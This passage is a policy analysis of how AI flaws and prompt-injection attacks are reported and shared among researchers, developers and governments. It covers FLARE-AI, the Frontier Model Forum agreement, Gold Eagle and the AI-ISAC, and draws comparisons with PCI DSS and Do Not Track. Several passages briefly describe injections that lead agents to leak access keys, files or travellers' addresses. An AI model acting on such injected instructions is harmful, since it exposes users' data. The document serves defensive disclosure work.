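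This definition gives the developer a lot of control over what counts. One of the paper's sample scope statements, for a language model without protections, excludes prompt injection. Anthropic's warning about prompt injection in its code-reviewing tool would have a similar effect on later reports. Cattell and colleagues address this with a "common use" clause, under which reviewing code from strangers would come within the tool's scope if enough people used it that way, even if the card excluded it. They did not set the threshold, and it would probably cause many of the disputes.

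FLARE-AI defines flaws more broadly, to include violations of implicit policies as well as written ones. This makes it easier to submit a report, but FLARE-AI has no panel, so each recipient decides alone whether to accept it.

### Legal protection for researchers

In March 2025, a group of 34 researchers called for better ways for outsiders to report flaws in AI systems. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises their three main proposals: a standard report, a central organisation to pass reports on, and legal protection for researchers acting in good faith.

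Researchers need protection because AI companies' terms of service may prohibit reverse engineering or automatic data collection. The hotel researcher, who probably used a script to run 120 attempts, could have broken such terms. Longpre and Appel want developers to publish rules for testing and offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke those rules.

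A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, not prosecutors or the owners of websites that the agent visits. Someone who tests an attack on five companies' agents therefore needs five safe harbours. FLARE-AI cannot grant this protection, but it lets people create and download a report without giving their names. This reduces the risk but makes it harder for engineers to ask the reporter questions. A researcher who wants to be paid will probably still have to use the company's own reward programme, so professional bug hunters may have little use for a shared form.

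FLARE-AI also lacks some functions of the proposed central organisation, the Disclosure Coordination Center, which would have set publication dates for sensitive flaws and handled requests for more time. FLARE-AI instead passes on the researcher's own plan. If two developers want different dates, the researcher has to negotiate with both or ask CERT/CC to do it.

### Leaks and floods

A collection of working attacks on AI agents would be valuable to criminals. FLARE-AI limits this risk by not storing reports by default, so there is no central archive to steal. But every recipient gets a copy. If each of *k* recipients has a chance *q* of leaking a report before the flaw is fixed, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

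1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

If *q* were, say, 2 percent, the risk would be about 4 percent with two recipients and 22 percent with twelve. This is a reason to send reports of dangerous attacks only to the affected developers and a coordinator, and to share reports of milder ones more widely.

Poor reports are probably a bigger problem. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, says that schemes like this often struggle to manage large numbers of reports, many of them not serious.

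Ordinary software projects have already had such a flood of reports. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. His talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes AI-written reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. The project stopped paying for bug reports on 1 February 2026. Later reports were much better but still numerous, and each took hours to days to assess. Large companies have also restricted reporting. Apple capped open reports in its reward programme (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*), and GitHub split its programme into a public and a private part (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

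FLARE-AI could make this worse, because a bad report sent to twelve organisations wastes time at all twelve. False reports about AI may also be harder to dismiss than false reports about code. Stenberg can check whether a function exists, but an engineer who can't reproduce a model's answer doesn't know whether the reporter invented it or got it by chance. Requiring reporters to give a success rate would help, though a dishonest reporter could invent that too.

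The obvious remedy is for one organisation to check each report before passing it on. Security researchers consulted about FLARE-AI suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings, since the same attack may be described in different words. But FLARE-AI keeps no reports, which protects them from theft but leaves it unable to compare new reports with earlier ones and filter out duplicates. Sending reports to CERT/CC first would solve much of this problem, if it had enough staff. The extra risk of keeping reports in one trusted archive seems worth accepting for prompt injections that work on several products.

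### Who receives reports so far

Longpre and colleagues write that several organisations that helped design FLARE-AI have committed to connect their systems to it. The organisations they consulted most closely were CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, the OECD, Hugging Face (which hosts AI models), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At launch, the demo delivered reports to only "a few organizations", which the launch post does not name. Carnegie Mellon University says one of the connections is to VINCE, CERT/CC's reporting platform. Reporters still have to download the file and send it themselves to any recipient that has not connected.

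Agreeing to receive reports is also a much weaker commitment than agreeing to act on them or tell competitors about them. No Chinese developers took part in the consultation or belonged to the group behind Gray Swan's late 2025 competition. The paper acknowledges that most of its experts came from North America and Europe.

Nobody has shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Early trials tested whether the form was usable. Security researchers used it to report real flaws they had found before, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who cannot identify the model. Longpre and colleagues left its effects on reporting rates and recipients' work for later study, and neither the launch post nor Carnegie Mellon's article gives usage figures. A fair test would count how many developers learned of a flaw they would otherwise have missed, because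 more reports could just mean more duplicates.

A bill in the US Congress, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, could give the idea official backing. Three members of the House introduced it in June 2026, and members of the FLARE-AI team advised on it. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST set up a national database of AI flaws, by itself or through universities and research institutions. Its definition of a flaw is nearly the same as FLARE-AI's, but adds that a flaw need not involve malicious intent or actual harm. The committee has passed the bill, according to its *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

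Reporting would remain voluntary under the bill, so a developer could ignore the database without penalty. NIST would also take on this work in the same year that it stopped trying to add details to every CVE record because it could not keep up.

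## The Frontier Model Forum agreement: sharing in confidence among competitors

The largest American AI developers already have a private channel for telling each other about attacks. In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in 2023, signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their most advanced ("frontier") models. The participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers information that one developer has and its rivals may not, whereas FLARE-AI helps an outsider reach many developers at once.

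### What the members agreed to share

The agreement is voluntary, and only member firms receive what the others share. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Anything that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, poisoned training data |
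| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Who the attackers are, how they get in, technical traces they leave |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking, acting autonomously |

The members also limited what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses. All are tied to safety or security, so a sales team may not use the information to tell customers about a rival's weakness. A company that receives an attack may run it against its own model, build a defence against it, or generate synthetic training examples from it to close a known gap.

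### What has changed hands

Before the agreement, the Forum had already arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and reports that OpenAI had published on misuse of its models.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on "dual-use" prompts, such as questions about biology that a student or a terrorist might ask. By May, the Forum was saying that the agreement's first year had led to concrete improvements in safety and security across its members.

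The Forum has not said how many reports members sent, which companies sent them, how quickly they arrived or what anyone fixed as a result. Some of this secrecy is necessary, but publishing a yearly count of reports and the average delay between a discovery and a warning would not help attackers. Without such figures, outsiders must rely on the Forum's claim that the channel works.

Comment and Control, which Guan first reported to Anthropic seven months after the agreement, would have been a good test of it. Google and GitHub belong to the same corporate groups as two other signatories, yet Guan had to tell them about the problem himself. Anthropic may have warned them privately, and GitHub did call the weakness a known issue, but there is no public evidence of a warning between the companies.

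The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to build further channels to governments. It has not named any candidates. Attacks that work on strong models tend to work on weaker ones too, so outside companies probably have more to gain from joining than members have from sharing with one another.

### Prompt injection is at the edge of the scope

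The agreement's wording is broad enough to cover prompt injection. An email that takes over an office assistant is an adversarial input that manipulates a model, and the permitted uses include defences against adversarial inputs.

The stated purpose is much narrower. The Forum says the sharing is meant to manage "key risks to national security and public safety", including biological, chemical, nuclear and advanced cyber threats, and restricts it to matters unique to frontier AI. An injection that made coding agents publish the access keys of thousands of software projects might count as an advanced cyber threat. An injection in a hotel review that made agents reveal travellers' home addresses probably would not, even if it worked on all six companies' agents.

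A second difficulty is that the repair may have to be made in the product rather than the model. The gaps that let data out in EchoLeak were ordinary web security problems in a particular product, and they don't obviously belong in a channel for weaknesses unique to frontier models. The Forum argues that a narrow scope is useful because it brings together the teams that work directly on each risk. If those are mainly model safety teams, the engineers who decide what an email assistant can access may never see the reports. The agreement is therefore better suited to sharing attack strings than lessons about tools and permissions, where lasting repairs tend to be made.

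The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed in August 2026, fits agents better. The CyberWire's *SAFE and sound* (2026) describes it as a Linux Foundation framework for confidentially sharing security incidents that involve AI agents. The alliance behind it has more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. SAFE could reach companies that build agents on other people's models, which would have to wait under the Forum's plan to begin with frontier developers. But details of an attack can leak from many more places in a group this large, so members may share less.

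### Why a rival would share

Suppose companies A and B sell competing browser agents, and each discovers one prompt injection a month that also works on the other's product. The figures are invented. Preparing a report takes $20,000 of engineers' time. Receiving one saves a company $100,000, because it can repair its agent before attackers find the weakness. Sending one also costs an average of $30,000 in lost business, because the rival may use the information to win customers.

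The table shows each company's monthly gain or loss in thousands of dollars, with A's result first. In the last column, a neutral body collects the reports and releases them only to companies that have contributed one.

| What the companies do | No rule | Reports go only to contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| A shares, B withholds | −50, 100 | −20, 0 |
| A withholds, B shares | 100, −50 | 0, −20 |
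| Both withhold | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without a rule, sharing costs a company $50,000 whether or not the other company shares. A company that considers only the current month will therefore withhold. If both withhold, each gains nothing, although each would have gained $50,000 if both had shared.

The companies will meet again next month, however, and that can change the calculation. Suppose each stops sharing for good once it catches the other withholding, and there is a 90 percent chance each month that the arrangement survives into the next. Sharing then brings each company $50,000 a month for an expected ten months, or $500,000. By withholding once, B saves $50,000 but puts its future gains at risk, which are worth 0.9 × $500,000 = $450,000. Sharing is the better choice if the chance of getting caught is at least

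50 ÷ 450 = 11 percent.

If the arrangement has only a 50% chance of lasting another month, future cooperation is worth just $50,000 to B, and B will share only if it is certain to get caught withholding.

It is hard to catch a company that withholds information, because it can always say that it found nothing. Public disclosure by outsiders helps. Guan published the dates of his reports, so Google and GitHub can see when Anthropic learned of the method and check whether it told them. A private channel among rivals probably works better when independent researchers are free to publish.

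The contributors-only rule removes the reward for withholding, because a company must share reports to receive them. But it doesn't guarantee cooperation. If B stays out, A has spent $20,000 on a report that nobody reads, so each company will contribute only if it expects the other to. A company can also satisfy the rule with trivial reports, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that too much low-value material burdens the people receiving it. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, requires its members to contribute a minimum amount of intelligence, but the Forum has not announced any minimum.

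Both remedies also assume that the companies are equals. If A's model is much more robust, most of the attacks B finds will fail on it, and B's reports may save A only $30,000. Then A loses $20,000 a month even when B shares faithfully, and a rule that makes A contribute would drive A out. The results of the public attack competitions suggest that this is realistic. A would need some other reason to stay, such as fear that one widely reported theft by a rival's agent would put customers off all the companies' agents.

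A body with more authority could impose such rules. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies reportedly plan an organisation modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong. An AI equivalent would have similar power only if companies could not do business outside it. It would be separate from the three companies' existing work together on safety. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September 2026 that this work had been under way for several weeks, as reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

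*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), an economic analysis by Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, showed that sharing lets firms reach a given level of security for less money, but also tempts each firm to cut its own spending and rely on what the others find. Without some incentive to prevent this, the benefits of sharing may never appear. An AI developer would be doing the same if it disbanded its red team because competitors were sending it the attacks they found.

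Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model of two competing firms, sharing more information gives a firm reason to invest more in security, and vice versa. The gains are greater for large firms and for firms whose products are close substitutes, which describes the Forum's members rather well. But both papers are theoretical, and their conclusions depend on assumptions about customers' reactions to security, which nobody has tested for AI agents.

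### What older exchanges have achieved

Other industries exchange threat information through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes them as central hubs for the owners and operators of important infrastructure in sectors such as water, finance and healthcare. A 1998 presidential directive led to their creation, and the banks opened theirs in 1999. Their longevity is some evidence that competitors can share security information, though it does not show how much harm the sharing prevents.

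Members of an ISAC usually have an easier decision about sharing than an AI developer does. A bank that warns others about a wave of fraudulent emails is describing a criminal's behaviour, while an AI developer that reports a successful injection is telling competitors about a weakness in its own product. For the bank, the $30,000 loss in the table would be closer to zero.

A government exchange, CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, has done much worse. It passes technical signs of attacks between organisations' computers. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes centralised government sharing, points out that participation has fallen by 65 percent since its peak in 2020. In 2024 the service had 18 federal participants and 87 others, which implies about 300 at the peak. The volume of indicators rose that year, but one private platform supplied 89 percent of the public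 collection.

This looks like the free riding that Gordon and colleagues predicted, with one large contributor and many recipients. But many recipients ignored the indicators because they came with too little context to act on safely, which is a simpler explanation. The lack of context would be at least as bad a problem for prompt injection, because a company can block a malicious internet address without much explanation but needs the kind of detail that FLARE-AI's form collects to act on an attack string.

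### Does the law deter sharing?

Companies give two legal reasons for caution about sharing. Antitrust law forbids competitors to collude, and a private channel between rivals can look like a place to do it. Companies also worry about liability, because a regulator or a customer who sued could use a developer's report that its own agent leaked data. The Forum argues in its brief that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties or lawsuits. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reporting, which requires a company to notify an authority after a specified event and does not involve the Forum.

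A US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (not to be confused with the agency CISA), addresses both worries. It gives companies liability and antitrust protection when they share signs of cyber threats, and defensive measures against them, with the government or each other. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* also lists confidentiality and a shield against regulatory enforcement among the law's protections.

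The law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since kept it going through short extensions, with gaps. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress for a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack, and that defenders need legal certainty to share information quickly. The House version of the bill includes the renewal, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it comes with limits on government pressure over online speech.

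The Internet Governance Project calls the legal obstacles "a myth". It cites a joint policy statement by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which distinguishes technical information about threats from commercially sensitive information such as prices and output. The group says the agencies have held for more than two decades that legitimate security sharing does not violate antitrust law.

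The agencies' view answers part of the antitrust worry well, but it covers only their own enforcement, and a private company can bring an antitrust case without their approval. It also doesn't help a developer whose customer sues over stolen data. Business groups have little evidence that the Act makes a large difference. Automated Indicator Sharing shrank between 2020 and 2024 while the Act was fully in force. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding their sharing, which matters more for a young industry than for banks with decades of practice.

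It is also unclear how much of the Forum's exchange the Act covers. The Act's definition of a threat indicator includes methods of exploiting a security vulnerability, and an email that makes an assistant leak files seems to qualify. A jailbreak that produces a recipe for a drug fits less clearly, because no one has broken into a system. Daniel said he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he would "absolutely" update them. He gave the example of distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training a second model on its answers.

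The Forum says that its legal arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. The antitrust risk probably differs between the three categories of information that members share. An attack string has little to do with prices or output. But if a company warns that its unreleased model has become dangerously good at hacking, competitors also learn how far the company has advanced, and they might adjust their own release plans. The antitrust agencies' assurance therefore applies more clearly to prompt injections than to capabilities of concern.

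### A playbook and an unfinished AI-ISAC

The US government has tried to build its own channels for sharing. In January 2025, CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, named after the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies. The playbook gives companies checklists for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems and explains what CISA may do with the reports, such as warning others. It would cover a weakness in an AI agent better than the Forum's agreement does. But reporting is voluntary, and the playbook depends on CISA, which has since lost staff and money.

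Six months later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across the country's critical industries. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and could cover vulnerabilities in AI models as well as phishing and malware.

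In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said that agencies were still circulating a draft memo on the center and that there was no timeline. Officials wanted to avoid duplicating private groups or designing the center so poorly that the industry would set up a rival. There has been no public sign since then that the center has opened. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying in August that a flexible way for industry and government to share information still "needs to be built".

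IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centers. The IT-ISAC serves technology companies and has an obvious interest in this answer, but the argument has some merit. A hospital that uses an AI agent to sort its email already has an ISAC for healthcare, and may not want to follow a second one. But the hospital can only report that its agent misbehaved. The company that built the model has to find out why, and a healthcare ISAC gives that company no particular reason to tell its competitors. An AI-ISAC would be most useful if it connected organizations that use agents with the companies that build the models.

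Government and industry also need somewhere to discuss these issues. For nearly two decades they used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which was set up in 2006 with no explicit focus on cybersecurity, but the administration ended it. In February, CISA was developing a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, that would allow working groups on particular topics. One group could cover the security of AI agents, although Andersen's examples were industrial control systems and undersea cables.

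The voluntary approach depends on the same law as private sharing. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the administration's plans for AI threats, including the AI-ISAC, rely heavily on collaboration that the 2015 Act makes possible. CISA has no place on the White House's new AI task force, and experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, 2026). On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset*, 2026). Criminals use AI to carry out these attacks, and a report about one may not describe any weakness in an AI agent.

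### Gold Eagle

The existing government channel is Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software bugs that AI finds. An executive order in June 2026 called for it, partly to coordinate scanning for such bugs, and the White House launched it on 14 July.

The administration justifies Gold Eagle by the number of vulnerabilities now being found. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that an official said discoveries had suddenly jumped, especially among organisations using the newest models to scan their systems. No single supplier sees how its bugs affect everyone else. In 2021, government and industry took months to track down a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in many commercial products, partly because few companies document the free code they use. A clearinghouse could in principle do such work faster. Officials said that Gold Eagle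 was already receiving reports and deciding which patches were most urgent.

Supporters also see it as a way to help organisations without access to the best models. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Costello, a participant, said it would "level the playing field" by passing on what AI had found. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said in the same article that companies' willingness to contribute could be one of its biggest challenges.

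Other experts doubt the government should be doing this at all. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing a great job and that the government should restore CISA's staff and relationships instead of creating something new. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, pointed out that the clearinghouse can coordinate scanning only among those who take part. Researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. She also thought the Treasury lacked the trust that researchers and suppliers have built up with CERT/CC and CISA. The Treasury's role makes some sense, since large banks were among the first users of Anthropic's Mythos model.

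The critics do see uses for it. Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse that confirmed reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, considers the worry about false reports a bit outdated because organisations have become better at using the new models. He thinks the government should concentrate on telling people about vulnerabilities and how to respond to them. That seems the most convincing role, because the government knows things about foreign hackers' targets that software suppliers do not.

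Gold Eagle receives reports through VINCE, the CERT/CC platform to which FLARE-AI is also connected. A report about an AI agent can therefore enter the same system, even though Gold Eagle was not built to handle such reports. If a prompt injection works on several products, a person would still have to contact each developer and negotiate dates.

CERT/CC may not have enough people for that. Moussouris said that it lacked the funding to hire enough analysts for a program of Gold Eagle's size, and that without more money reports could wait for weeks or months. A flood of software bugs would then delay reports about AI agents too. She also warned that a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities would attract criminals and foreign governments. Adding prompt injections would make the store even more dangerous, because an injection with no complete fix could stay useful to a thief for years, whereas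 software bugs are removed from the store once suppliers patch them.

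## Payment card security and Do Not Track: an enforced standard and an ignored one

Developers of AI agents have a commercial reason to ignore any rule that makes an agent identify itself or ask before it buys. Shops had a similar reason to neglect card security, because protecting card numbers costs money and customers can't see whether a shop does it. Advertisers also had a reason to ignore Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to track people across the web. Shops that take cards have to accept the card companies' security standard, but most websites ignored Do Not Track.

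### How a card rule reaches a shop

Visa announced security rules for online businesses in 1999 and put them into effect in 2001. Mastercard, American Express and Discover followed with their own programmes, and Worldpay, a payment processor, says that shops accepting several cards struggled to comply with them all. In December 2004 the card companies replaced these programmes' requirements with a common standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS).

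Two years later the same four companies and Japan's JCB founded a council to maintain the standard. PCI Security Standards Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006) promised that common rules and audit procedures would make compliance cheaper and quicker. The council writes the standard and approves the assessors, but each card company runs its own compliance programme. A chain of contracts makes the standard enforceable.

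1. The shop needs an account with a bank, called an acquirer, that collects card payments for it.
2. The acquirer's agreement with Visa obliges it to make sure that its shops follow PCI DSS.
3. The acquirer writes the same duty into its contract with the bookshop.
4. If the bookshop pays another company to store or process card numbers, it has to get a written commitment from that company too.

To prove compliance, a shop that takes more than six million Visa or Mastercard payments a year generally needs a yearly audit. Most smaller shops fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, and some also need an approved company to scan their systems every quarter.

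Penalties follow the same chain, with the card company charging the acquirer and the acquirer recovering the money from the shop. After criminals broke into the network of Genesco, an American shoe and hat retailer, Visa charged Genesco's banks more than $13 million, and the banks passed the bill on to Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that the charges were unlawful penalties. An acquirer can also close a shop's account, and few shops could survive without card payments.

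### What a certificate is worth

Many companies that pass an assessment do not stay compliant. Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, reported that 27.9 percent of the organisations it examined in 2019 had maintained full compliance, down from 55.4 percent in 2016. The measure is strict because one missing control counts as failure, and Verizon's customers are not a random sample of shops.

Certified companies have also suffered some of the largest card thefts. Heartland, a payment processor, passed its assessment in April 2008 and announced the following January that criminals had broken into its systems. They took about 130 million card numbers. Target received its certificate in September 2013, two months before thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers.

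Visa said in 2009 that no company had been found compliant at the time of its breach. That claim is hard to refute, because investigators who search a large company after a theft will nearly always find some requirement it missed. An assessor checks only a sample of systems on particular days, and a company can fall out of compliance the week after. It is also unclear how many thefts the standard has prevented, since there is no comparable group of shops that took cards without it. Shops cannot openly reject PCI DSS, but it has been much less successful at keeping them compliant all year.

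### How the Do Not Track signal worked

In 2007 campaigners asked the US Federal Trade Commission for a "Do Not Track" list modelled on the Do Not Call registry, but the list never appeared. In July 2009 the researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm tried something simpler, a Firefox add-on that attached a short opt-out message to every request the browser sent, according to *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track* (Hoyt, 2020). Stamm wrote the first version in a few minutes.

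The final message was "DNT: 1", which meant the user preferred not to be tracked. "DNT: 0" meant the user allowed tracking, and no message meant the user had not chosen. The website and any advertising company with content on the page received the signal. The signal blocked nothing, so it worked only if the recipients chose to respect it.

Firefox offered the Do Not Track setting in January 2011, and Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome all followed by the end of 2012. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, set up a working group to decide what the signal meant and what websites should do about it.

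### What "tracking" meant, and who could switch the signal on

After more than two years, the group still hadn't agreed on a definition of "tracking". Tene and Hughes (2014) interviewed participants for *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* and found disagreement even about technical facts. Yahoo's Shane Wiley argued that scrambling a user's identifier was enough to separate the data from the person. The academics Edward Felten and Jonathan Mayer replied that the data stayed personal as long as somebody could reverse the scrambling.

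The advertising industry also wanted to exempt targeted advertising, which had prompted the signal. The group rejected this proposal, which came from the Digital Advertising Alliance (Out-Law News, *Targeted advertising to be subject to 'do not track' standard*). The alliance left the group in September 2013 and called the process a failure (MediaPost, *Digital Ad Alliance No Longer Aligned, Pulls Out Of Web Privacy Initiative*). In a poll that year, 16 participants supported the group's existing plan and 26 opposed it, by IAPP's count.

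The other dispute was about defaults. In May 2012 Microsoft said Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless the user turned it off. Advertisers had been willing to negotiate over a setting they expected most people never to change, but a default in a widely used browser threatened their business. Within a week the group had a draft that barred browsers from sending the signal without the user's explicit consent, according to Computerwoche's *Standards group to bar IE10 from claiming 'Do Not Track' compliance*. Google, Yahoo and Adobe argued that sites could ignore Internet Explorer's signal, and Yahoo said it would do so.

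The argument against the default has some force, because a signal that a browser sends for everybody doesn't show what a particular user wants. But the same reasoning lets a website treat the absence of a signal as permission, although a user who never opened the settings page has not agreed to anything. By the time Microsoft dropped the default in 2015, most of the trust in the group had gone.

The group's procedures made delay easy. Its chairs could not impose a decision, and participants could reopen old questions. By March 2014 the list of issues had reached 242. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, told Tene and Hughes that the industry was best served by no agreement, because companies could keep tracking users while the talks continued. Tene and Hughes think this treats a divided industry as a single body, and some company representatives said they worried more about their rivals than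 about the privacy campaigners. They agree, however, that companies lost nothing by stalling, because no law would take effect if the talks failed.

W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) eventually defined tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across several contexts, and keeping, using or sharing data from that activity outside the context where it occurred. But it set no requirements for how websites responded. A website could instead name the rules it claimed to follow. The group drafted one set of rules in a companion document but never completed it as a standard.

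By then the few large sites that had respected the signal were giving up. Twitter stopped in May 2017 because no industry-wide approach had emerged, it said, and Reddit later gave a similar reason for taking no action. About 23 percent of American adults had the setting on in November 2018, according to a survey by the search company DuckDuckGo, so the signal did not fail for lack of demand. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because, in the words of the closing notice, "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019). So few people sent the signal that it helped trackers to recognise those who did, and Apple removed it from Safari that March.

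### The same signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC), launched in 2020, is technically almost identical to Do Not Track. The browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request. Unlike Do Not Track, GPC lets people exercise a right that already exists in some US states, to stop a business from selling or sharing their personal data.

*An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two California rules that show how much a rule's wording matters. The older one requires commercial websites to disclose how they respond to Do Not Track, and a site can comply by stating that it ignores the signal. The newer one requires businesses covered by the state's privacy law to treat an opt-out signal as a valid request to stop selling or sharing the user's data.

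The newer rule led more websites to honour GPC. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back*, a 2023 study of about 25,000 popular websites, found that the number honouring it rose from 235 in November 2022 to 715 in January 2023, when amendments to the state's privacy law took effect. By November 2023 it was 814. Many of the other sites may not have sold data or been subject to the law. Some sites removed the link that let visitors opt out by hand, and most of those then offered no way to opt out.

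Compliance is still poor among sites that do appear to sell or share data. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, examined the ones among these sites that record a visitor's choice in a form outsiders can read. Between December 2023 and April 2024, only 43 to 45 percent of them consistently recorded the opt-out. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GPC*, cites a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites, which found that Google ignored the signal in 86 percent of cases.

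Enforcement has happened, but slowly. California settled with the cosmetics chain Sephora for $1.2 million in 2022 and fined PlayOn, a school sports company, $1.1 million in 2026. Disney's $2.75 million settlement in February 2026 was the largest under the state's privacy law at the time, according to Clark Hill's *California Imposes Largest CCPA Fine to Date on Disney*. Disney takes in that much in about 15 minutes. A company that compared only the fine with its advertising income might well take the risk, though it would also have to consider legal fees and bad publicity.

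California is now trying to close the gaps. From the start of 2027, browser makers must offer an opt-out signal (The Markup, *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse*, 2025), though the law does not specify which one. On 4 December 2026 the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy (2026), proposed rules that would recognise GPC by name. The rules would also require businesses to honour a signal before loading technology that sells or shares data. Because a web page loads in pieces, an advertiser's code may otherwise collect data before the consent banner appears.

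### Four conditions for a standard that holds

These cases suggest that a standard needs an agreed definition, a test for compliance, someone who can exclude or punish those who fail it, and a cost that falls on all competitors alike.

| Condition | PCI DSS | Do Not Track | GPC in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A detailed list of requirements | Agreed late, with no duties attached | "Sale" and "sharing", as state law defines them |
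| Test | Audits, scans and questionnaires | None with any authority | Outsiders can see some signs; the rest takes an investigation |
| Sanction | Charges, or loss of card payments | None | Fines and court orders |
| Who bears the cost | Every shop that takes cards | Volunteers only | Every business the law covers |

The test matters because a company can easily claim falsely that it complies. In 2002 the W3C issued P3P, a format for websites to describe their privacy practices to browsers. Internet Explorer, the only major browser to adopt P3P, blocked some cookies from sites without an acceptable description. Thousands of sites responded by posting false descriptions.

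Sanctions and equal costs depend on each other, as a small model shows. Let *c* be the cost of following a rule and *L* the extra profit a firm loses if it follows the rule while every rival ignores it. If a share *s* of its rivals comply, the firm loses only *L* × (1 − *s*). If it ignores the rule, it has a chance *p* of getting caught and losing *F*. The firm will comply when

*c* + *L* × (1 − *s*) < *p* × *F*.

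Suppose that *c* is $1 million a year, *L* is $4 million, and a firm that cheats has a 10 percent chance of losing $20 million, so that *p* × *F* is $2 million. If all its rivals comply, the firm pays $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million. If only half of them comply, following the rule costs $3 million, so the firm will break it. The tipping point is when 75 percent of rivals comply. The same rule and penalty can lead to nearly full compliance or to collapse, depending on how many firms follow the rule at the start.

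With no penalty, as under Do Not Track, the firm never complies, however many others do. A shop that could lose the ability to take card payments has so much at stake that it complies even if the chance of getting caught is small. For agents, this favours a rule that all large developers adopt on the same day over a pledge that they join one at a time, because compliance with the rule starts above the tipping point.

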